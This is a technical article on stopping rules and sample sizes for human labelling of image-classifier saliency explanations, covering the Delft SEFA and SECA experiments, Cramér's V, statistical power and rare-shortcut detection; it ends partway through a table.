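# When to stop labelling model explanations: saturation and stopping rules in interpretability studies

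## What annotators do with model explanations, and what can saturate

Explanation annotation is a method for studying image classifiers. People look at the parts of a picture that an explanation method marks as important to a model's prediction and write down what they see, such as "flash light", "stripe" or "orange". Researchers pool these words over many pictures to infer which visual features the model uses to tell one class from another. Labelling takes time and money, and at some point another batch of pictures no longer changes the answer. That point is hard to find, mainly because a labelling study produces several answers, which stabilise at different points.

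An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes a picture's pixel values and returns a score for each class in a fixed list, such as "ambulance" and "moving van". The class with the highest score is the prediction. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its predictions fit a large set of example pictures. No programmer writes the rules behind the scores, and the finished numbers mean little to a human reader. The network may have learned what ambulances look like, or only that the ambulances in its training pictures tend to stand on grey road.

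### Explaining one prediction and explaining a model

Most attempts to explain an image classifier's output begin with a saliency map, which gives every pixel a value for how strongly a small change in that pixel would affect a class's score. If $S_c(x)$ is the score of class $c$ for picture $x$, the simplest map is the gradient $\partial S_c(x)/\partial x$, which software can draw as a heatmap. Plain gradients give speckled maps, so *Global Interpretation of Image Classification Models via SEmantic Feature Analysis (SEFA)*, a master's thesis from Delft (Soilis, 2020), used SmoothGrad. This technique adds random noise to several copies of the picture, computes a gradient map for each copy and averages the maps. Soilis found that ten copies per picture were enough.

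A saliency map is a local explanation, which concerns one prediction on one picture. A global explanation concerns the model's behaviour towards a whole class. Soilis illustrates the difference with a classifier that guesses the gender of pedestrians. "Why does the model classify this picture as male?" is a local question, while "does the model associate a bag with the female class?" is a global one. Stacking up local maps does not answer the global question, because the bag's position varies between pictures, and pixel 200 may matter in one picture but not in the next.

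Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, discuss a well-known case in which about 20% of the horse pictures used for training in PASCAL VOC, a standard benchmark, carried a watermark that models learned to use as a shortcut. Someone looking through heatmaps could easily miss a shortcut that appears in a fifth of one class, and Hinns and Martens consider it infeasible to review large numbers of maps by hand. Even for a single picture, one map may be incomplete. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) cites earlier work arguing that many different maps can often explain the same classification equally well.

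A heatmap also lacks words. It shows where the evidence is but very little about which attributes count there, as *TextCAM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out. A bright patch on the side of an ambulance could mark the stripe, its orange colour or the lettering. *TextCAM* uses a vision-language model, a network trained on pictures and text together, to describe the attributes, whereas in explanation annotation people describe them.

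### The labelling pipeline

Soilis built one version of the pipeline, and *What do You Mean?* (Balayn, Soilis and colleagues, 2021) reworked it for crowd workers under the name SECA. Both versions start with a random sample of images. The model classifies each image, and SmoothGrad produces a saliency map for it. Both versions record the class the model predicted, even when it is wrong, because the aim is to explain the model, including its mistakes. For example, a van that the model mistakes for an ambulance is recorded as an ambulance.

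Annotators then see each picture next to a copy with the heatmap laid over it. In Soilis's design, they draw a box around each highlighted area, name the element inside it in one word ("hair") and add attributes ("long", "black"). They are not shown the predicted class, because knowing it might lead them to look for features that fit. They type their answers into free text fields instead of choosing from a menu. Soilis feared that ready-made options would steer people and leave out unforeseen concepts, and accepted that different people would use different words for the same thing.

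Reconciliation clears up those differences by merging different words for the same concept into one label. Soilis corrected spelling and then mapped synonyms by hand, so that "cap" became "hat". Balayn and colleagues automated the job by clustering words according to their numerical similarity in a language model. This correctly joined "tooth" with "teeth" and "belly" with "stomach", but it also grouped the lobster's antenna with words for network equipment. It merged "hand", "fingers" and "thumb" too, which is a loss if the finer distinction matters. The number of concepts in a study therefore depends partly on how aggressively someone merged the words.

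It also depends on how a study treats a word that only one of several annotators used. Soilis proposes a majority vote, which keeps an element if at least half of the annotators named it in that picture. Balayn and colleagues wanted as many different concepts as possible, so they kept the contributions of every worker who had spent a minimum time on the picture. With three workers per picture, the vote would drop a concept that only one of them noticed, while the other rule would keep it if that worker had spent the minimum time.

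The annotations form a table with one row per picture and one column per concept, meaning a named visual element or attribute. Each cell holds a 1 if annotators found the concept in the marked area of that picture and a 0 if they did not. A further column holds the predicted class. Researchers can add columns for combinations ("stripe" and "window" in the same picture) and for absences ("no flash light"), which quickly widens the table. In Soilis's pedestrian study, the full set of elements, attributes and combinations allowed 1,265 different queries, or 3,932 with absences included.

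The last step ranks the columns by how strongly they are associated with the predicted class. A chi-square test, which compares the counts in the table with those expected by chance, first removes columns that show no significant association at the 5% level. If 1,265 columns had no real association, about 60 would still pass this test by chance. The strength of the association matters more, and both Delft studies measure it with Cramér's V.

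### Cramér's V on a small table

Cramér's V runs from 0, for no association between a concept's presence and the predicted class, to 1, for a perfect one. Take 100 invented pictures, of which a model calls half ambulances and half vans, and the concept "stripe":

| | Predicted ambulance | Predicted van | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe present | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Stripe absent | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

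If stripes had nothing to do with the prediction, each of the four cells would hold about 50 × 50 / 100 = 25 pictures. Every cell is off by 15. The chi-square statistic adds up the squared differences, each divided by the expected count, which gives 4 × 15² / 25 = 36. Then

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N \cdot \min(r-1,\; c-1)}} = \sqrt{\frac{36}{100 \cdot 1}} = 0.6$$

where $N$ is the number of pictures, $r$ the number of classes and $c$ the number of values a concept can take. Since a concept is either present or absent, $c$ is 2 and the minimum is always 1.

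Doubling every count would double chi-square and leave V at 0.60, so labelling more pictures does not by itself raise V, but it does make V more stable. If the annotator had missed the stripe on one of those 40 ambulances, V would be 0.58. In a table of 20 pictures with the same proportions, one missed stripe would lower V from 0.60 to 0.50.

V depends on how common a concept is as well as how well it distinguishes the classes, so a rare concept ranks low even if it appears in only one class. In Soilis, the attribute "short" appeared in 70% of the pictures the model classified as male and 9% of those it classified as female, for a V of 0.61. In a task with three classes, American lobster, great white shark and tench (a freshwater fish), "lobster claw" appeared in 80% of the lobster pictures and in none of the others, and scored 0.85. "Brown lobster claw" also appeared only in lobster pictures,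 but in just 21% of them, and scored 0.39.

Concepts that the classes share have an even lower V. Annotators found a tire in the marked areas of 64% of the ambulances and 61% of the moving vans, and the V for tires was 0.02. The model may well respond to tires, but they do nothing to separate these two classes. V also has no sign, so a researcher has to look at the frequencies per class to see which class a concept indicates.

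### Three results that settle at different times

A concept with a high V is a candidate mechanism. A mechanism is a concept, or a combination of concepts, that the labels associate with a predicted class. It remains a hypothesis about what the model uses until someone tests it causally, for example by painting over the stripe and running the model again. The top mechanisms are the $k$ with the strongest association, and the researcher fixes $k$ in advance. Their ranking is often the result people care about most.

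Whether a ranking has settled depends on how much of it a researcher needs. Soilis reports three analyses of the ambulance and van task, each on 300 labelled pictures. "Stripe" had a V of 0.51, 0.54 and 0.49, and the combination of stripe and window came second twice and first once. The top two were the same each time, but their order changed. The ranking also depends on the statistic. When Soilis fitted a decision tree to the vehicle labels instead of computing V, "emergency light" came second, although it was not among the ten highest values of V.

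The list of concepts found usually takes longer to saturate than the ranking. Soilis counted 103 distinct elements and attributes for the vehicle pictures and 68 for the pedestrians, and some of the concepts in such lists turn up in only a few pictures. A lemon on the plate beside a lobster adds an entry to the list but doesn't change the rank of the claws. So the list can keep growing long after the top of the ranking has stopped changing. In the Delft experiments, the top of the ranking settled after 100 to 300 pictures, depending on how weak an association one wanted to catch. The list can also saturate first. With a small vocabulary, every concept may be on the list by the second batch, while two concepts with nearly equal V keep changing places in the ranking. Completeness has two meanings here. Image coverage is the share of pictures whose explanation contains at least one mechanism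 from a given list. Sample coverage is the estimated share of all concept occurrences, seen and unseen, that belongs to concepts already found.

Some automated methods fix the list of names in advance. Hinns and Martens had a segmentation model, which outlines and names objects in a picture, look for twelve parts per class that they had chosen with the help of ChatGPT. The list of names cannot grow, so only their ranking can still change. A feature nobody thought to list cannot be named, although the segmentation model can also run without a prompted list.

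Agreement on the labels of a single picture depends on the annotators, and adding more pictures does not improve it. In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018), annotators grouped maps of a network's internal activity into visual concepts and named them if they wished. They agreed strongly about which activations deserved a name but only partly about the names. Balayn and colleagues also found differences in naming. Crowd workers wrote "oyster" or "shrimp" where trained annotators had written "shellfish", and distinguished a shark's caudal fin from its dorsal fin where trained annotators had written only "fin". A third or fourth annotator may add nothing new to a picture, but that would be little evidence about the next picture. Soilis assigned one annotator to each task to avoid ambiguity, so there was no agreement between annotators to measure.

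"No more information" therefore means nothing by itself. Labelling is saturated when another round is expected to change a stated result by less than a stated amount. A round is a batch of pictures that people label before anyone recomputes the results and decides whether to stop. Researchers need to state both the result and the amount before they can write a stopping rule, which is a condition, fixed before labelling starts, that ends the labelling when met.

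The purpose of the study normally determines which result to pick. Balayn and colleagues distinguish validation from exploration. An auditor doing validation has a hypothesis, for instance that the model recognises ambulances by the red cross and the flash lights and not by the blue sky behind them. The auditor needs dependable values of V for those few concepts, even if many rare concepts remain unseen. A developer who is exploring has no hypothesis and wants to find unusual concepts too, so a stable top five is a poor reason to stop. Anyone presenting individual pictures to a court or a client needs agreement on those pictures, regardless of the rest of the table.

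### An invented ambulance and van study

The three results are easier to tell apart with numbers. The following study is invented. A classifier sorts pictures into ambulances and vans, and annotators label its explanations in rounds of 40 pictures. After five rounds and reconciliation, the table looks like this:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Rounds | 5 |
| Pictures per round | 40 |
| Pictures in all | 200 |
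| Concepts found | 60 |
| Image-concept pairs | 600 |
| Concepts seen in exactly one picture | 12 |
| Concepts seen in exactly two pictures | 8 |

An image-concept pair is a 1 in the table, meaning that the concept is present in the marked area of that picture. The 600 pairs fill 5% of the table's 12,000 cells (200 pictures × 60 concepts), an average of three concepts per picture. This is close to the 2.8 annotations per picture that Balayn and colleagues report for crowd workers who took their time. The pairs are spread very unevenly. The 12 concepts seen once and the 8 seen twice account for 28 pairs, while the other 40 concepts account for 572, an average of just over 14 each.

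Suppose the model calls 100 of the pictures ambulances and 100 vans. A concept seen in one picture then has a V of 0.07, and a concept seen in two pictures of the same class has a V of 0.10. Neither passes the chi-square test at the 5% level, so 20 concepts, a third of the list, cannot enter the ranking. A researcher who cares only about the top mechanisms could delete these rare concepts without affecting the ranking, but for someone who wants the full list, they are the best clue to how much is still missing.

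## How many labelled images were enough in the SECA and SEFA experiments

One experiment has directly measured how many labelled images it takes for the results to stop changing. Soilis ran it on the SEFA method for the thesis, and Balayn and colleagues reported it again, with some changes, in their SECA paper. Both recommend 300 images. For someone who needs only the strongest concepts, Soilis gives 100 as enough, while the SECA paper gives 200 in one place and 100 in another. All these figures come from tasks with two or three classes.

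### Four tasks with 800 labelled pictures each

Soilis used one network design, Inception-V3, for all four tasks. For two of them, the network was already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into classes. For the other two, Soilis fine-tuned the network, training it further on images from the task.

| Task | Classes | Version of Inception-V3 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
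| Pedestrians (female, male) | 2 | Fine-tuned | 76.25% |
| Vehicles (ambulance, moving van) | 2 | Pre-trained | 77% |
| Fish (American lobster, great white shark, tench) | 3 | Pre-trained | 88% |
| Fish with background bias | 3 | Fine-tuned | 97.56% |

The pedestrian pictures come from street surveillance footage, cropped to the head and upper body. The last task has the same three classes as the third but exploits the backgrounds of the pictures, which show sharks in the sea, lobsters on a dish and tench in someone's hands. Soilis fine-tuned the network on these classes alone so that it would rely on the backgrounds, and wanted to see whether an obvious bias shows up with fewer labels.

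For each task, one person labelled the marked areas of 800 pictures. The two annotators, Soilis and the doctoral candidate supervising the thesis, split the tasks between them and agreed beforehand on names and level of detail. Soilis then drew 400 of the 800 pictures at random and analysed them in full. The reference was the resulting list of every concept and combination that passed the chi-square test at the 5% level, each with its V. Soilis then analysed samples of 20, 30, 40 and so on up to 400 pictures in the same way, compared each result with the reference, and repeated the procedure ten times to average out chance differences between draws.

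The comparison used recall, precision and mean absolute error. Recall is the share of the reference's concepts that also pass the test in the sample. Precision is the share of the sample's concepts that are also in the reference. Suppose the reference has 50 concepts, a sample of 100 pictures yields 40, and 36 are on both lists. Recall is then 36/50, or 0.72, and precision is 36/40, or 0.90. The mean absolute error is the average absolute difference between a concept's V in the sample and its V in the reference.

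### Strong concepts turn up early

Recall over all concepts was mediocre, reaching only about 0.6 for the pedestrian task and 0.8 for the other three tasks even with 400 images. For the pedestrian task, a second sample as large as the reference therefore still missed about two in five of the reference's concepts. The results were different when Soilis sorted the concepts by how strongly they were associated with the predicted class.

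| V in the reference | Soilis | Balayn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 or more | All recovered with about 100 pictures | Recovered with 100 pictures |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Reliably recovered with about 300 | For all concepts above 0.2, recall of at least 0.9 with 200 pictures and close to 1 with 300 |
| Below 0.2 | Not reliably recovered, even with 400 | More exposed to sampling noise, and in need of more pictures |

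As the samples grew, the results of the ten repetitions also became more spread out for concepts below 0.2 and less spread out for stronger ones.

In a task with two equally common classes, a concept that occurs in only one of them must appear in a little under a tenth of that class's pictures to reach a V of 0.2, and in more than a quarter of them to reach 0.4. Soilis reports a V of 0.19 for grey windows, which were marked in 9% of the ambulances and none of the vans. The watermark found in about 20% of the PASCAL VOC horse pictures would have a V of 0.33 if the other class had no watermarks, which puts it in the band that needs about 300 pictures. A shortcut that affects 5% of a class would fall below 0.2, where the experiment gives no sufficient number of pictures.

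Whether that matters depends on what these weak concepts are. Soilis suggests that concepts below 0.2 are outliers that made the list because of the random draw. Balayn and colleagues say that some may be noise from the saliency maps, such as an object that happens to lie next to the important one. Others may affect the model's behaviour, but only rarely, and a developer who is exploring the model would want to find those.

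Recovering all the strong concepts from 100 pictures is also less impressive than it sounds, at least in the two-class tasks, because many of those concepts are combinations that share a part. In one of Soilis's analyses of 300 vehicle pictures, five entries had a V of 0.4 or more, and all five contained "stripe", either alone or with a window, the side of the vehicle, a mirror or a tire. The corresponding pedestrian list had nine such entries, all of which included "long" or "short", nearly always describing hair. A sample with enough pictures to establish the stripe tends to establish its more common combinations too. For these tasks, 100 pictures were therefore enough to find one or two dominant features. The fish task had a wider range of strong concepts, with different body parts for each animal.

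V itself stabilised with fairly few pictures. In all four tasks its mean absolute error was well below 0.10 at 100 pictures. The error fell below 0.05 and levelled off after about 150 pictures in the ImageNet tasks and about 170 in the pedestrian task. Balayn and colleagues give exact figures for the fish task, where the error dropped from 0.2 with 20 pictures to 0.026 with 300.

However, an average over many concepts can hide a large error in one of them. The attribute "short" had a V of 0.61 among Soilis's examples, but only 0.44, 0.37 and 0.43 in three other analyses of 300 pedestrian pictures. Soilis does not give the sample size behind the 0.61, so a small sample may explain the high value, but even the other three values fall on both sides of the 0.4 threshold.

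Neither study measured how often the leading concepts kept their order. Recall counts a concept as recovered if it passes the test, even if it comes first in the reference and ninth in the sample. An error of 0.026 is small compared with a V of 0.8, but errors of that size could easily reorder three concepts in one analysis of the fish task, where V was 0.81 for "grey shark body", 0.80 for "orange" and 0.79 for "orange lobster claw".

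### Why more pictures lower the precision

Precision fell as the samples grew. For the fish task, Balayn and colleagues report a precision of 1 for the smallest samples, 0.93 with 200 images and 0.90 with 300. (They give the first value for 10 images, although their smallest sample had 20.) Soilis found the same gradual decline in all four tasks. The decline seems strange at first, because more labels should improve the results.

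This happens because small samples miss many weak or rare concepts. With two classes, a concept needs a V of about 0.44 to pass the test in a sample of 20 pictures, but only about 0.10 in a sample of 400. An average combination appeared in 1.9% to 3.1% of the pictures, depending on the task, which means less than one picture in a sample of 20 and about 8 to 12 in a sample of 400. The short list from a small sample therefore consists mostly of strong concepts, which are also in the reference. Larger samples add weaker concepts, many of which are not in the reference.

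Red hair shows how such a mismatch arises. Annotators marked it in 4% of the pictures classified as female and in none classified as male. If the classes are equally common, a sample of 400 pictures contains about eight cases, which is enough to pass the test. A second sample of 400 might contain only three, which is too few. Red hair then appears on only one of the two lists, although the model has not changed.

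Both studies counted the concepts on a sample's list that were not in the reference. The number of these "wrong" concepts with a V of 0.2 or less grew from about 100 pictures onwards for the pedestrians and the vehicles, and from about 150 for the two fish tasks. Balayn and colleagues found that precision stayed above 0.9 at every sample size once they left out the concepts with a V below 0.2. They used counts because they could not split precision by strength as they had split recall. A small error in V can move a concept into another band, and the comparison would then treat a correct concept as a mistake.

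Calling some of these concepts wrong is too harsh. If the sample has eight pictures with red hair and the reference only three, the sample is closer to the truth. Falling precision is therefore a poor reason to stop labelling. Stopping at the highest precision would mean labelling 20 pictures, where the list is reliable mainly because it is so short.

### Task complexity mattered less than expected

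Soilis expected harder tasks to need more labels. Vehicles should have needed more than pedestrians, since the pictures contain a greater variety of things, and three classes should have needed more than two. The deliberately biased fish model, on the other hand, should have needed fewer, because more of its concepts would belong to a single class. None of these differences appeared clearly in the curves. To find out why, Soilis compared the labels of the four tasks:

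| Task | Classes | Different elements and attributes | Average frequency of a combination | Concepts with V of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 2 | 68 | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| Vehicles | 2 | 103 | 3.1% | 0.03% |
| Fish | 3 | 110 | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Fish with background bias | 3 | 96 | 2.3% | 2.02% |

Soilis's explanation is that opposing effects cancelled out. The vehicle pictures had a larger vocabulary than the pedestrian pictures, but their concepts occurred together more often. The fish task had an extra class, but many of its concepts, such as the lobster's claw, belonged to one class only and were easy to pick up. The biased fish model's labels were only slightly more class-specific than those of the original, so there was little reason for it to need fewer pictures. Balayn and colleagues also think the effects balance each other. The one small difference they mention is that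 the pedestrian task needed about 20 more pictures than the fish task before recall came close to 1.

These explanations are plausible, but Soilis and Balayn and colleagues arrived at them after seeing the results. Three characteristics could explain almost any pattern across only four tasks. A proper test would vary one characteristic at a time, for instance by adding classes while keeping the kind of picture the same.

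Part of the similarity also comes from the comparison itself. The formula for V implies that two concepts with the same V are about equally easy to detect in any task with the same number of classes, so sorting concepts by V removes much of the difference between tasks. Without the sorting, the tasks did differ. The pedestrian task had the smallest vocabulary but the lowest overall recall. If vocabulary size were the main obstacle, one would expect it to have the highest.

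The experiments provide little evidence about models with many classes. If the classes are equally common, 300 images provide 150 per class in a two-class task, 100 in a three-class task, and only three in a hundred-class task. Soilis expects tasks with many classes to need considerably more labels, because each concept's appearances would be spread over more classes. Balayn and colleagues also call for experiments with more classes.

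### Where the thesis and the paper differ

The thesis and the paper describe the sampling differently. Soilis took the smaller samples from all 800 pictures, including the 400 that made up the reference, so on average half the pictures in each sample were also in the reference. Balayn and colleagues drew the reference first and took the samples from the other 400. Their design is better because someone who labels a fresh set of pictures wants to know whether it would lead to the same conclusions, and shared pictures make the agreement look better than it is.

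The thesis reports lower precision than Balayn and colleagues do, although the overlap would lead one to expect the opposite. Soilis gives a precision of about 0.7 for the pedestrians and 0.8 for the three ImageNet tasks, while Balayn and colleagues have 0.90 for the fish with 300 pictures. The difference may come from how the two methods build combinations. Soilis's table included combinations of all concepts found in the same picture. Balayn and colleagues first tested the single concepts and then combined only those that had passed, which leaves fewer columns that can pass by chance. Neither document discusses the discrepancy, so this explanation is a guess.

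At 400 pictures, the sample is as large as the reference and the two are interchangeable, so precision and recall should be about equal. The figures in Soilis's thesis roughly fit this, with 0.8 for both measures in the ImageNet tasks and 0.7 and 0.6 for the pedestrians. The paper's figures are harder to reconcile. Its precision of 0.90 at 300 pictures suggests that overall recall at 400 should be only a little below 0.90, yet Balayn and colleagues concede that it might not seem satisfactory. They also give two different values, 0.04 and 0.07, for the spread of the fish task's precision. For the complete list, including weak concepts, the thesis's precision of 0.8 looks safer, and it would mean that one in five listed concepts is missing from the reference.

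The thresholds for recall were about 100 pictures for strong concepts and about 300 for moderately strong ones, with or without shared pictures, so the overlap did not produce them. However, the paper does not independently confirm the thesis's results, because both use the same tasks and Soilis is an author of both.

### Agreement between samples and completeness

Soilis calls the reference "ground truth", and the quotation marks used in part of the discussion are apt because the reference is only another sample, of 400 pictures. A recall of 1 means that a smaller sample led to the same concepts as this larger one. The list could still be incomplete, because a concept missing from all 800 pictures cannot lower any of the three measures. A concept that occurs in one picture in a thousand has a 45% chance of being absent from all 800.

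The comparison cannot reveal errors that affect the sample and the reference alike. In each task, the same person labelled all the pictures. If that person consistently overlooked mirrors, both lists would lack mirrors and would still agree. The same goes for anything SmoothGrad fails to highlight. Soilis points out that different annotators labelled the vehicles and the fish, so one person's habits cannot explain why the curves look alike. That is a fair argument about the similarity between tasks, but it does not show how much a list would change if a second person labelled the same pictures.

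The ten repetitions also provide less evidence than ten separate studies would, because they all draw on the same 800 pictures. Any two samples of 400 share 200 pictures on average. For the fish, Balayn and colleagues report that the error in V varied by only 0.001 between repetitions at 300 pictures. That figure measures how much the result varies between samples from this set, and another 800 pictures could give a different average.

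The choice of pictures may also have helped. ImageNet's validation set, which is kept out of training, has only 50 pictures per class, so Soilis added training pictures. These must make up at least 700 of the 800 vehicle pictures and 650 of the 800 fish pictures. Networks usually classify pictures they have trained on more accurately than new ones, which may have made the link between concepts and predicted classes clearer. The pedestrian collection contains several pictures of some people, and two pictures of the same person in the same coat provide less information than two pictures of different people. Soilis mentions the repetition but does not estimate its effect.

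Soilis describes no correction for running over a thousand tests on the pedestrian table, so some of the concepts on both lists will be there by chance. In the later experiments, Soilis dealt with this by ignoring everything with a V of 0.2 or less. That cut-off is sensible for samples of 300, but Soilis chose it after looking at these same curves. It also gives little protection in very small samples. With 50 pictures and two classes, a concept needs a V of about 0.28 to pass the test, so any chance result that passes will already be above the cut-off.

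Balayn and colleagues conclude that 300 pictures are enough when crowd workers do the labelling. This is an extrapolation, because they measured the curve on labels from trained annotators and tested the crowd workers in a separate experiment. Crowd workers' wording varies more, which can split a common concept into several rarer ones that need more pictures.

A limited search, which did not check the papers citing the two studies, found no independent replication and no later study that publishes a labelling curve. Relabelling four sets of 800 pictures would take roughly 30 to 55 hours at the pace Soilis reports, but a re-analysis would not need new labels. Balayn (2023) published sets of pictures from the three kinds of task, with their saliency maps and manual annotations, in *Datasets for the evaluation of explainability methods for computer vision models*. The companion page by Balayn,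 Soilis and colleagues (2021) links to the code and result files. Someone could use these materials to try to settle the disagreement over precision and to check how soon the order of the top five concepts stops changing.

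## Setting a target and a minimum number of images before labelling starts

The Delft figure of 300 pictures applies only to recovering concepts with a V of 0.2 or more in tasks with two or three classes. A researcher with another goal can use two calculations from general statistics to set a minimum before labelling starts. A power calculation gives the number of pictures that will probably reveal an association of a given strength. A detection calculation gives the number that will probably include at least one example of a concept of a given frequency.

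### What the study must not miss

To set a usable target, researchers need to decide on the smallest effect that matters and how much risk of missing it they will accept. Both depend on the purpose of the study.

| Purpose | Smallest effect that matters | Tolerated chance of missing it (examples) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a named hypothesis | A value of V for each named concept | 10% |
| Listing the main mechanisms | A value of V for any concept | 20% |
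| Searching for rare shortcuts | A frequency within one class | 5% |

Power is the probability that a test detects an effect that exists, so a 20% chance of missing the effect means a power of 80%. *Statistical Power Analysis for the Behavioral Sciences* (Cohen, 1988) proposes 80% as a convention for researchers who have no better basis for choosing.

An auditor who hopes for a negative result should ask for more images. Suppose the hypothesis is that an ambulance classifier does not rely on the blue sky. With 50 pictures and two classes, a chi-square test at the 5% level has only a 29% chance of detecting a V of 0.2, so a non-significant result for "sky" would be very weak evidence for the hypothesis. Cohen reports a survey by Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer of 54 psychology journal articles, seven of which treated a non-significant result as confirmation of the research hypothesis. The median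 power of those tests to detect a medium-sized effect was 25%.

The smallest V that matters is easier to choose when V is expressed as frequencies. Cohen calls 0.1 small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large, but advises researchers to write out the proportions they want to detect and not to take the labels too literally. With two equally common classes, a concept that annotators mark in 55% of one class's images and 45% of the other's has a V of 0.1. Frequencies of 60% and 40% give 0.2, and 70% and 30% give 0.4. A concept that occurs in only one class reaches 0.1 when it appears in about 2% of that class's images.

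A very low threshold lets in concepts of doubtful value. Balayn and colleagues added dates and city names to pedestrian pictures so that a model would learn to rely on the text. "Coat" passed the chi-square test with a V of 0.19, because it appeared in the marked areas of 13% of the pictures of women and 2% of the pictures of men. The coats were always next to the text, so the saliency maps may have spilled over onto them.

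V is the wrong scale for rare shortcuts because it is low for anything rare. Frequency within the class is more useful. *ConEx* (2026), an automated explanation method, uses the share of a class's pictures that contain a concept as one of two criteria for keeping it. This filter suits a list of main mechanisms, but it would discard the concepts that someone looking for rare shortcuts wants to see.

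### How many pictures reveal an association

With two classes, a concept passes the chi-square test at the 5% level if its statistic exceeds 3.84. A concept with a true V of 0.2 will pass in some samples and fail in others, because the counts vary by chance. The distribution of the statistic over many samples depends on one number, the noncentrality parameter λ. The documentation of Pingouin, a statistics package for Python, gives it as the number of observations times the square of an effect size $w$. For a concept that is either present or absent, $w$ equals V, so

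$$\lambda = nV^2 \quad\text{and therefore}\quad n = \frac{\lambda}{V^2}.$$

The two-class case shows where λ comes from. The square root of the statistic, signed by the direction of the association, is roughly normal, with mean $V\sqrt{n}$ and standard deviation 1. To pass the test, it has to exceed 1.96, the square root of 3.84. If $V\sqrt{n}$ were exactly 1.96, half of all samples would pass. For 80% to pass, $V\sqrt{n}$ must be 0.84 higher, at 2.80, and for 90% it must be 1.28 higher, at 3.24. Squaring these values gives a λ of about 7.85 for 80% power and 10.51 for 90%. With three classes, the threshold is higher, and λ rises to 9.64 and 12.65.

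Cohen's tables give the following numbers of pictures, counted over all classes together:

| V | Two classes, 80% power | Two classes, 90% power | Three classes, 80% power | Three classes, 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 49 | 66 | 60 | 79 |
| 0.2 | 196 | 263 | 241 | 316 |
| 0.1 | 785 | 1,051 | 964 | 1,265 |

Halving V quadruples the number of pictures. Going from 80% to 90% power is much cheaper and adds about a third.

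These numbers fit the Delft thresholds well, though neither Delft study made this comparison, which uses Cohen's method. Soilis's figure for a V of 0.4 or more was about 100 pictures, which give a 98% chance of detecting a V of exactly 0.4 with two classes and a 96% chance with three. The figure for a V of 0.2 to 0.4 was about 300 pictures, which give a 93% chance of detecting a V of 0.2 with two classes and an 88% chance with three. With 400 pictures and two classes, the chance of detecting a V of 0.1 is only 52%, which is why even the largest samples missed so many weak concepts.

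The fit is partly guaranteed, because both studies counted a concept as recovered when it passed this same test. The fit suggests the formula works for tables of labelled explanations, but it can't show that the labels are right.

The calculation also explains why overall recall stayed so low. If a concept's true V is just high enough to pass in the reference sample, it has only an even chance of passing again in a second sample of the same size. In a sample half as large, the chance is 28%. Cohen cites work by Tversky and Kahneman showing that most psychologists believed a barely significant result would very likely be significant again, even with half the sample.

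### How many pictures reveal a rare concept

Someone searching for a shortcut first has to see it. If a concept appears in a share $p$ of a class's pictures, the chance that a random sample of $n$ pictures from that class contains it at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

Setting this to 95% and solving for $n$ gives the minimum per class:

| Share of the class's pictures with the concept | Pictures of that class for one sighting | Pictures of that class for two sightings |
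|---|---|---|
| 4% | 74 | 117 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

Two sightings are a sensible target if a single one could be a slip of the annotator.

The same formula limits what a researcher can claim after finding nothing. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, remind surgeons that if a complication has not occurred in $n$ operations, its true rate could still be up to about $3/n$, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. They give this rule for $n$ above 30. If none of 150 ambulance pictures has a watermark, then up to about 2% of all ambulance pictures could still have one.

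The count should include only pictures from the class in question. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, notes that the rule also works within subgroups such as age groups. Classes are the subgroups here, so 300 pictures split evenly between two classes give a limit of 2%, not 1%, for a shortcut confined to one class.

These minimums assume that annotators notice every concept in the images they label. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects, as well as how many patients it followed, before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. In labelling, too, a count of zero may mean that annotators missed the concept. In one of the fish tasks, Balayn and colleagues' crowd workers never mentioned a few concepts, such as lemon, probably because these were small and in the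 background. If annotators notice a concept in only 80% of the images that contain it, the minimum rises from 74 to 93 images for a concept in 4% of the class, and from 299 to 373 for one in 1%.

Seeing a concept takes far fewer pictures than showing a statistically significant association between it and the class. If a concept appears in 4% of ambulances and no vans, Cramér's V is 0.14, and a test with 80% power needs about 385 pictures, 192 of them ambulances. If it appears in only 1% of ambulances, the test needs about 1,560 pictures. A researcher who sees a suspicious watermark once or twice should therefore test its causal effect instead of labelling more pictures until the association is significant.

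Such a test could follow the method of Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*. They added an artificial pattern to a few training pictures of one class and trained a network on the altered set. Then they pasted the pattern onto test pictures and counted how often the predicted probability of that class rose by more than a set amount. Once an annotator has first spotted a pattern, the test needs no more annotators.

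They also found that networks can learn a shortcut from very few pictures. They tested noise patterns of varying strength and several small shapes as shortcuts in three collections of 50,000 or 60,000 training pictures. With the strongest noise pattern, three altered pictures were enough for the networks to learn a clear association in every case they tested. Accuracy on unaltered test pictures hardly changed, so the usual check would not have revealed the problem. CIFAR-10, one of the collections, has 5,000 training pictures per class, and someone would have to label about 63% of the class to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of three altered pictures. Noise spread over a whole picture is an extreme case, and an annotator might have no word for it anyway. Still, no frequency is low enough to guarantee that a shortcut is harmless, and a threshold of 1% reflects how much labelling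 the researcher can do.

### Correction for many tests

The sample sizes for V assume a single test, which may be right for an auditor with one hypothesis. But anyone listing mechanisms tests every column of the table, and some columns will pass by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) runs 300 sentences from film reviews, a sample as large as the one Balayn and colleagues recommend, through a language model with random weights, which has learned nothing. Some of the model's internal measurements still correlate with the sentiment of the reviews at the 5% level. The title refers to a brain-scanning study that found "significant" activity in a dead salmon shown photographs of people, because the researchers had not corrected for the number of tests.

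The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. An auditor with five named concepts would test each one at 1%. The effect on sample size, for two classes, is smaller than one might fear:

| Number of tests | V = 0.2, 80% power | V = 0.2, 90% power | V = 0.4, 80% power | V = 0.4, 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 196 | 263 | 49 | 66 |
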